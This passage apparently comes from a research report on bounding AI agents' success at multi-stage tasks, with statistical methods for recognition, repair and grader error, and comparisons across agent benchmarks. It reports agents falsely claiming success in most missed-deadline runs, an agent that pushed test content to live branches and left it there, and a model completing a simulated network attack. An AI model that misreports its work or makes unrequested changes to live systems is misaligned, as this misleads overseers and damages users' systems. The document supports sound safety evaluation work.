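The evaluator can use the refusal design, which lets a trial continue after a wrong declaration. In the running example, this raises the chance of attainment from 0.667 to 0.833. The resulting factor doesn't make the upper bound too low for any value of c, because a wrong declaration never ends the trial but sometimes ends the agent's chances in a complete run.

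Using 0.833 for all four stages gives a looser upper bound of 0.482, while the true value is 0.216 with certain repair and 0.103 without repair. If a false declaration in the last stage ends the run, the evaluator can keep 0.667 for that stage, which lowers the bound to 0.386.

Old trials that stopped at a false declaration are still usable, but the result depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose an agent never attains a stage in 20 trials, and eight of them end in a false declaration.

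| Treatment of the eight trials | Attained | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Count them as failures** | 0 of 20 | 0.139 |
| **Leave them out** | 0 of 12 | 0.221 |
| **Count them as attained** | 8 of 20 | 0.606 |
| **Continue them and see no attainment** | 0 of 20 | 0.139 |

The first treatment is unsafe if agents can return. Leaving out the eight trials is valid if an agent that returns has the same prospects as one that starts fresh. Counting them as attained doesn't require that assumption, but it makes the limit too high to support a claim of inability. Continuing the trials is worth the extra steps because it keeps the limit at 0.139 and makes it valid for agents that return.

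The refusals must give the agent at least as much information as it could get in use. A bare "not complete" may help less than an error message that names the fault. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of feedback with seven coding models. On terminal tasks, rejecting the agent's claim of completion and telling it to continue raised average success by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the wording and timing. Having a separate model run its own tests and report specific faults raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 points. On tasks from code repositories, the two methods gave similar gains.

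An evaluator estimating d should reveal as little as possible, but for an upper bound on attainment it is safer to reveal too much.

### Other ways to get a bound that is too low

**A helper may supply the declaration.** If the trials count a stage as passed only when the agent correctly declares it finished, the rate in the running example is 0.545. But if, in actual use, a person or a script watches the server and starts the next stage when the server responds, the right factor is 0.667. Over four stages, using 0.545 gives an estimate of 0.089, when it should be 0.198.

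Chen and colleagues measured how much such help could matter by replacing only the final report of each run. If the report always claims success, InternVL3.5-38B's pass rate rises from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 18.9% to 28.9%. The other eight models compared do worse, partly because some tasks require a report such as "open" or "off". A report that is always correct raises every pass rate to the rate at which the agent reached the goal, 39.9% for InternVL. An evaluator who used 17.4% for each of four similar stages would understate the chance of attaining all four by a factor of about 28.

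**The evaluator may count d twice.** The rate of 0.545 already includes d, so multiplying it by d = 0.818 again gives 0.446 per stage and 0.040 over four stages, less than half the correct 0.089. This mistake is easy to make when trials require the agent to submit an answer, as those of Højmark and colleagues do, because the results look like plain attainment rates. The evaluator makes a smaller version of the same mistake by including d for the last stage when the harm does not depend on the agent noticing that the stage succeeded.

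**The grader may miss successes.** Orzechowski and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the same unchecked runs from their transcripts. It accepted none of the 23 file transfers that had missed the deadline, but it also accepted only 13 of the 33 that had succeeded. If a grader missed successes at that rate in each of four stages, the product of the stages' measured success rates would be about 40 times too low.

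The result was worse when the task was to delete a file from every site. Agents succeeded in 40 of 56 runs, and the judge accepted none. An evaluator who relied on the judge would calculate a 95% upper limit of 0.052 for something agents did 71% of the time. The judge had returned no usable verdict in 44 of these runs. Counting those 44 as successes gives an estimate above the true count of 40, as an upper bound requires. For the file transfers, the same rule gives 21 of 56, which is below the true count of 33. An evaluator setting an upper bound needs to have measured how often the grader misses successes, even if the grader rarely passes failed runs.

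**The check may come too early.** Transferred files take time to appear at the other site. Based on the times Orzechowski and colleagues recorded, a check of the 56 unchecked transfers would have found no successes after 10 seconds, 15 after 20 seconds, 33 after 30 seconds and 36 after 40 seconds. If a complete run leaves enough time for a slow transfer to finish, the stage trial should too.

Agents can also succeed by routes that skip a milestone, which breaks the assumption that every stage is necessary.

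### Why measuring d may not tighten the bound

Including d as a factor can raise an upper limit even when d is clearly below 1, because the evaluator has to allow for uncertainty in both factors.

With no attainments in 20 trials, the 95% upper limit for the attainment rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 0.139. These trials provide no information about d, since the agent never had a success to recognise. To estimate d, the evaluator needs planted trials, which start from a finished stage. Suppose the agent recognises the success in 14 of 20 such trials. A simple way to keep the total error at 5% is to allow 2.5% for each factor. The upper limits are then 0.168 for attainment and 0.881 for d. Their product is 0.148, which is higher than the 0.139 from attainment alone, even though the evaluator has run twice as many trials.

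| Recognitions in planted trials | 97.5% limit for d | Limit for recognised success |
|---|---|---|
| **14 of 20** | 0.881 | 0.148 |
| **12 of 20** | 0.809 | 0.136 |
| **6 of 20** | 0.543 | 0.091 |
| **35 of 50** | 0.821 | 0.138 |

With 20 planted trials, the bound improves only if the agent recognises 12 or fewer. If it recognises six, the bound falls to 0.091, which is a worthwhile reduction. At a recognition rate of 70%, even 50 planted trials barely lower the bound.

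Splitting the error equally causes part of the problem. If the evaluator allows 4% for attainment and 1% for d, the limits with 14 recognitions are 0.149 and 0.902, and their product is 0.134, slightly lower than the bound that leaves d out. But the evaluator must choose the split before seeing the data, because trying several and reporting the lowest product would raise the true error rate above 5%.

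A joint limit avoids the split. Robert Buehler proposed one in 1957 for the product of two success probabilities. The evaluator first ranks all possible results from weakest to strongest evidence of success. The upper limit is then the largest product for which a result at least as weak as the observed one would have more than a 5% chance of occurring.

Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example of the reverse problem, setting a lower limit on reliability. A system needs both of its parts to work. One part passes all six of its tests, and the other passes all eight. Splitting a 10% error equally between the parts gives a lower limit of 0.417 for the system, while Buehler's method gives 0.681. The split limit assumes that both parts are as unreliable as their separate limits allow, but then both would be very unlikely to pass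 every test.

The difference is much larger for the forty failures at four milestones. Splitting a total error of 2.5% four ways gives each milestone a limit of 0.398, and the product of the four limits is about 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 16,600 from the joint calculation. If all four success rates were 0.398, the probability of forty failures would be 1.5 in a billion, so the split limit allows for a case that the data practically rule out. However, the joint rule used here gives a limit only if every trial fails. To get a limit when a few trials succeed, the evaluator needs to have ranked those results in advance as well.

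Reserving half of the error for d would raise the joint limit from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 8,600, so the evaluator would gain only if the product of the limits for d across the stages were below 0.52.

Li also warns that finding a joint limit requires optimisation, and that a search that stops early errs in the unsafe direction. For an upper limit, it may miss the largest product and report a smaller one. In Li's example, reporting 0.7225, a plausible result from an unfinished search, instead of 0.681 would reduce the coverage of the supposed 90% limit to at most 88.7%. Li's method maintains bounds above and below the exact answer and reports the safe one.

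These calculations also require the limit on d to hold whatever has happened earlier in the run. If an agent recognises planted successes less often than its own, the measured d is too low, and so is the bound. Habits that last for a whole run, such as always or never loading the page, can also make the bound too low. Setting d to 1 keeps both problems from affecting the recognition factor.

### Setting d to 1 or using a measured value

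The argument for setting d to 1 when claiming that a model *cannot* do something is that recognition is easy to improve from outside. In the unchecked file transfers, the agents reported 24 of their 33 successes, a d of 0.73, and falsely claimed success in 21 of the 23 runs that missed the deadline, an f of 0.91. With the outside check, the same models lost no runs to either error. The check added 5% to 17% to the model bill for the two models whose costs Orzechowski and colleagues could measure. Low recognition is therefore a weak safeguard, because a misuser who knows what a finished stage looks like could write a similar script or watch the screen.

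Setting d to 1 does not by itself make a bound from trials without help valid for an agent with a helper, because help can also raise attainment. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a separate reviewing model raised the rate at which agents solved the terminal tasks, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. Orzechowski and colleagues found that adding the exact target, the success condition and the deadline to the instructions cut the number of missed deadlines from 23 in 56 runs to eight. The evaluator should therefore run the attainment trials with the best helper a user could plausibly add, and let each trial continue after a false declaration.

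A check can hurt an agent's performance. When Zhang and colleagues' harness asked Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck its work on a web deployment, the agent pushed test content to the live branches and left it there, failing a task it had passed without the recheck. In the stage model, the check raised u, the chance of undoing a success. An upper bound that ignores this effect is higher than necessary but still holds.

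A measured d makes sense for a *fixed deployment*, where the developer controls the model version, instructions, tools, feedback and budget, and wants to know how often the system will finish a task. Setting d to 1 would needlessly overstate the risk and, if the task is desirable, the system's usefulness. Because d depends on the software around the model, including the feedback it provides, the developer has to measure d again whenever that software changes.

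Measuring d also matters more for some agents than for others. Leaving d out of four stages overstates the result by only about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate in the simulated houses was 0.98, but by a factor of about 28 for InternVL, whose rate was 0.44. But an agent with such a low d also has the most to gain from a helper, so the measured value lowers the estimate most for the agents where a small software change could most easily make the measurement obsolete.

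A developer who needs to show that a risk is below some threshold can start by setting d to 1. If the resulting upper bound is below the threshold, the developer doesn't need to run recognition trials. If only the estimate with measured d is below it, the safety claim depends on keeping the deployment as it was during the trials, so the developer also has to show that users can't add a completion check, a helpful script or a person who tells the agent when to move on.

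## Checking the model against complete runs

Complete runs are the only direct check on an estimate built from stage trials, and they are informative only if the agent sometimes finishes. An evaluator can therefore test the method on easier tasks of the same kind before relying on it for a task the agent has never completed.

### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator runs the stage trials, fits both the simple product and the extended chain to them, and records the two predictions. The evaluator starts the complete runs only after recording the predictions, so neither fit uses their results.

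In the running example without repair, the simple product predicts a success rate of 0.198 over four stages, and the extended chain predicts 0.103. With 100 trials per stage and 100 complete runs, a true rate of 0.103 would fall about 2.3 standard errors below the simple product's prediction. A test with this much data would reject the simple product roughly six times out of ten. If the predictions were 0.002 and 0.001, the evaluator would need about 13,000 complete runs to distinguish them reliably, even if the predictions had no uncertainty.

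To test the model against complete runs, the stage rates have to come from separate trials. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a navigation benchmark, calculates its stage rates from the complete runs, so their product always matches the overall success rate and the match does not test the model. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds practice networks for testing hacking agents, reports the same kind of rates. These rates cannot separate the difficulty of later targets from the difficulty of keeping track of a long run. Separating the two would require starting agents at each stage from a standardised state.

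A mismatch has several possible causes, and each calls for a different follow-up.

| Complete runs succeed | Possible cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **More often than predicted** | Repair | Count returns in the transcripts, and let stage trials continue after a wrong declaration |
| **More often than predicted** | Skipped or reordered milestones | Look for successful runs that never met one of the milestones, or met them in another order |
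| **More often than predicted** | A cause shared between stages | Check whether the runs that do well in one stage also do well in the next |
| **Less often than predicted** | Missed recognition | Compare announced and unannounced starts |
| **Less often than predicted** | Poor intermediate states | Start the next stage from states that complete runs reached, and then from correct ones |

Agreement between the model and complete runs can also be misleading, because errors in opposite directions may cancel. In the running example, a return probability of about 0.89 would make the simple product correct by accident. The evaluator should also compare the predicted and observed numbers of returns, mistaken completions and runs that reach each stage.

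### The ten-task calibration study

Højmark and colleagues made the first such comparison for language-model agents. They used ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, and ran either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 on each task. They did 100 complete runs of every task and 100 trials of every milestone, with the same instructions in both.

The complete runs were graded in two ways. Strict grading required a correct submission at every milestone, in order, and a correct final answer. The other method required only a correct final answer.

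| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Complete runs, strict | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent script** | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Debugging program** | 0.364 | 0.452 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Marathon pace** | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **Collatz sequence** | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| **Secret santa** | 0.317 | 0.398 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| **Scavenger hunt** | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
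| **Food sales** | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| **Fibonacci square** | 0.248 | 0.328 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| **Freon volume** | 0.556 | 0.649 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| **Double then double** | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Under strict grading, only one task's complete-run rate fell outside the 97.5% interval of its milestone estimate. When only the final answer counted, seven did, and all seven estimates were too low. Two of those misses, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, are weak evidence because the complete-run rate exceeded the upper limit by less than two percentage points and had a standard error of over four points. The other five are hard to explain by chance, and for the scavenger hunt the estimate was half the observed rate.

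The good fit under strict grading supports multiplying stage rates when the agent must pass every milestone in order. However, those rates already included part of recognition, so the study doesn't show that multiplying attainment rates alone would have fit equally well.

### The outlier

The only miss under strict grading came from a task in which GPT-3.5 had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 trials passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions looked poor. All 100 trials of the second milestone started from those seven transcripts. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1%, compared with 1% in complete runs.

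When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Given how rarely the agent passed the first stage, that figure implies that it passed the second in more than half of the trials from the human-written solution, compared with almost none from its own work. The estimate was too low when the second stage started from the agent's own work and apparently too high when it started from the human-written solution.

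The first interval was also too narrow. A hundred trials from seven transcripts contain much less information than a hundred trials that each start from a different transcript. If one in seven first-stage successes left a workable program, a sample of seven would include none 34% of the time. An evaluator should therefore calculate uncertainty using the starting transcript as the unit.

Luck may also have contributed, since the 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the upper limit of the estimate, 26% of sets of that size would still include at least one success.

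### Recognition and alternative routes

Of the 1,000 complete runs graded under both rules, 582 ended in a correct final answer, and 461 of those also had every milestone right and in order. The other 121, about a fifth of the successes, reached the correct answer without following the prescribed path.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimates to alternative routes to a solution, and some of the agents' behaviour fits this explanation. One milestone required a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model did the calculation in marathons per hour. In another task, an agent that had failed earlier milestones could still guess the next answer from 12 possibilities.

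The recognition model covers other cases. Agents sometimes solved a milestone but forgot to submit the result, which in the model's terms means they attained the stage and moved on without declaring it. The stage trials also ended at the first submission, so an agent could not return to a stage after submitting a wrong value.

Stalls caused by missed recognition can't explain these underestimates, because they lower the success rate of complete runs. Only unreported successes and later repairs could explain them, and the published counts do not show how many of the 121 runs contained either. In the scavenger hunt, for example, each file holds a puzzle that leads to the next, so an agent that reached the end had probably solved most of the puzzles. Yet 33 of the hunt's 79 successes failed strict grading. The agents may have left answers unsubmitted or searched the folders directly.

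Transcripts could settle this. If the correct milestone value appears in the agent's working but not in a submission, the agent completed the stage without reporting it. If a wrong submission precedes a correct one, the agent fixed a mistake. If the value never appears, the agent probably guessed or took another route.

To account for unreported successes, the model needs an arrow from the attained state to the next stage. For repairs, it needs a return probability. For an alternative route, it needs either a separate path or a milestone broad enough to cover both routes. Suppose the website agent could use either of two server programs, with success rates of 0.4 and 0.5. If the outcomes are independent and the agent has time to try both, its chance of getting a server running is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, whereas a milestone that covers only the first program would give 0.4.

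The order of the milestones also matters. In the "Build product" task that Phuong and colleagues used, an agent could install the web framework Flask before signing up for a data service, although the milestones list signing up first. Their Bitcoin task suits the method better because the agent has to download the software before creating a wallet, and create the wallet before generating an address.

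### Later comparisons

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the closest later replication. It gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real software projects. Each request started a new conversation, in which the agent worked on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked every submission, but the agent never saw the results.

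Agents completed an average of 95% of requests when they received them one at a time. Raising that rate to the twentieth power gives 0.36. In the chains, 39% of attempts passed every request at its own step without ever breaking a working test (strict success), and 51% ended with all tests passing (final success). As in the ten-task study, the product roughly matches the strict success rate but is lower than the final success rate.

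Repair explains the difference between the strict and final rates. Depending on the agent, 14% to 33% of failed tests passed again later in the chain. A strict rate of 39% implies that about 4.6% of requests go wrong. If each of these is treated as a mistaken completion and the return probability is set to 0.14 to 0.33, the extended model gives a final success rate of 0.44 to 0.53, which includes the observed 0.51. However, this agreement is not a check on held-out data, because the return rates come from the same runs. They also count tests instead of requests.

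In the same study, when all earlier requests were correct, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code, with an average drop of one percentage point. A human-written prepared start can therefore be a fair substitute, at least in programming, for a stage the agent has finished, but not for one it wrongly believes is finished. In the chains, requests that began on broken code failed about twice as often as those that began on working code. Part of that difference arose because harder requests tended to follow a mistake, but the requests that began on broken code failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents attempted them on the developers' code.

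The agents decided for themselves when each request was finished, so these completion rates already depend on how well they recognized completion. The hidden tests ran only after an agent submitted its work, so they don't measure how often an agent finished a request without noticing. The comparison therefore gives no separate estimate of d.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested 19 models on simulated web services that agents operate through application programming interfaces (APIs). For chains of 20 subtasks, the product of the separate success rates was 41.4%, but agents completed 74.4%. For chains of two, the prediction and the result were almost equal.

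Wan and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that chains check only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. The second is that a model that copes with the early parts of a simulated world tends to cope with the later parts. The median successful run used 14 tool calls for 20 nominal subtasks, which supports the first explanation because many of the subtasks cannot have needed separate work.

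The product also counts reporting errors too often, because each separate subtask requires a correct written answer, while a chain requires only one at the end. This is a more extreme form of the double counting of declarations. The 41.4% prediction implies a failure rate of 4.3% per subtask. If written answers caused half of those failures, counting that failure risk once instead of 20 times would raise the prediction to 63%.

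Reporting errors matter at the end of the chain. In 169 of 219 failures, the agent left the software in the correct final state but gave a wrong, incomplete or missing answer. Scoring only the state would raise the success rate from 74% to 94%. Two of the simulated worlds produced 167 of those failures, so their frequency seems to depend heavily on the task. Many of the agents may also have recognised that they had finished and then filled in a field wrongly, so these failures are a poor measure of d.

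*Imaging-101* (2026) shows that an agent can fail a stage test and still succeed overall. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on scientific imaging tasks, with separate tests of the plan and the program's parts. The published rates imply that the model succeeded on 17 of 57 complete tasks. It had passed both stage tests on only five of those 17, and had failed both on three. Agents sometimes revised their work after seeing the results, and sometimes a different algorithm was good enough.

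### Predictions that are too high

Agents can also do worse on a stage in a complete run than when they attempt it on its own. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents usually passed the image-alignment and movement-tracking stages in isolation, but passed them less often in the full pipeline. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 could also perform the final statistical comparison on its own, but no complete run passed it.

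To find out why the final stage failed, the researchers inserted correct data at two points in the agents' pipelines. If poor intermediate states were the only problem, correct inputs should have restored success. The results showed that poor tracking alone did not explain the failure. The experiment could not distinguish between the remaining possible causes, which include a shortage of budget, lost information and missed recognition.

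*ChainWorld* (2026) describes a failure that looks more like a failure to recognize success. It joined separate desktop tasks into chains and classified 320 failed runs. One category, "early-subtask fixation", covers agents that kept working on the first task while later ones barely began. The label doesn't show whether the first task was already complete. If it was incomplete, the agent was right to continue, so a run is evidence of a lower d only if a check shows that the task was complete.

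### A kill-chain product of 0.084 and a measured rate of 0.60

Risk models can produce much larger discrepancies when stage rates come from elsewhere. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a kill chain, a sequence of phases that an attacker must complete. For one kind of attack on a company network, the paper's phase probabilities multiply to 0.084. In a simulated network, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten runs, a rate of 0.60. The paper treats the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question.

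Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The exact 95% interval for six successes in ten runs is 0.26 to 0.88, which excludes the product. An earlier evaluation of the same model found three successes in ten, and its interval of 0.07 to 0.65 only just includes the product.

The inputs are a more likely source of error. The phase probabilities came from estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, a different scenario in which other phases are the bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues varied the probabilities of the two phases that matter most in the simulated network, but the product ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.12. The simulation also gave agents a fixed way into the network, but removing the initial-access phase from the product raises its highest value only to about 0.19, less than a third of 0.60.

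Leaving out recognition can't explain why the product is below the measured rate, because including d as a factor would lower the product further. Repair or a shared cause could raise the true rate above the product, but the comparison doesn't test either explanation. Testing them would require phase trials with the same model, network and budget. Anterola and colleagues use the measured 0.60 to calculate harm and keep the product only as an illustration.

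### Testing the chain itself

A model can predict the overall success rate correctly and still be wrong about the steps the agent takes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) introduced TraceToChain, a procedure that checks two further properties of a fitted chain. The procedure builds the chain's states by clustering steps with similar features, such as the tool used, whether the agent was retrying, and any error code.

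The first check, for memory, compares the fitted chain with a *second-order* chain, in which the previous state matters too. The second-order chain always fits at least as well but has more parameters, so the comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra one:

**ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)**

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains, which measure how well each chain fits the data, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of parameters. A positive ΔAIC favours the simpler chain.

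This check can reveal clustered recognition failures. The earlier count table has 100 steps from the attained state, of which 40 came directly after attainment and 60 came later. Suppose the agent recognised its success on 24 of the first 40 steps but on only six of the later 60. The pooled rate is still r = 0.30. Separating the two sets raises the log-likelihood by 14.7, but the second-order chain needs six more parameters. ΔAIC is −29.3 + 12, or about −17, so the evaluator should reject the simpler chain. With these counts, an agent that doesn't notice its success at once would be unlikely to notice it later.

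The second check uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare predicted and observed completion times among successful runs. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both checks. The combination matters because the timing test accepted all 15 simulated datasets that had second-order memory, while AIC rejected all 15. Both checks accepted all 30 datasets from ordinary first-order chains.

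For the held-out test, the researchers simulated 400 runs for each of seven types of agent, fitted a chain to half of them and used it to predict success in the other half. For each type, they recorded the largest difference between predicted and observed success at any step limit up to 50. The median of these differences was 0.048 and the maximum was 0.053. Errors of that size are unsurprising with 200 test runs, since a 40% success rate has a standard error of 0.035.

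However, a program generated all of these runs by following an absorbing chain. The test shows that TraceToChain can recover such a chain from noisy data, but not that real agents behave like one. There is evidence that history matters in real runs. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated tool-use tasks in which one unusual call went with a 22.7-point increase in the chance that the next call would be unusual too.

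An evaluator who wants to estimate d also has to change the features used for clustering. Tool names and error codes look the same whether or not a silent web server is running, so the clustering would probably merge the working and attained states. Adding the result of the hidden check as a feature keeps them separate. The timing test also needs a supplement because it examines only successful runs, and two chains can predict the same completion times but very different numbers of successes.

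### What to disclose

A report that uses the extended model should include:

- **The stopping rule.** Say what ends a stage trial and whether the agent can continue after a wrong declaration. In the running example, this choice and the definition of success move the stage rate from 0.545 to 0.833.
- **Grader error.** Give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the number of labelled runs behind them, and separate values for declared and undeclared stages.
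- **The assumed return probability.** Say whether c is a measurement or a guess, and give the results for c = 0 and c = 1.
- **The source of each parameter.** Identify the agent, task, budget and kind of prepared start behind every value, and mark those that come from expert judgement or another scenario.
- **The results with d = 1.** Print them beside the main estimate, using stage rates that do not already include recognition, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the agent missing its own successes.
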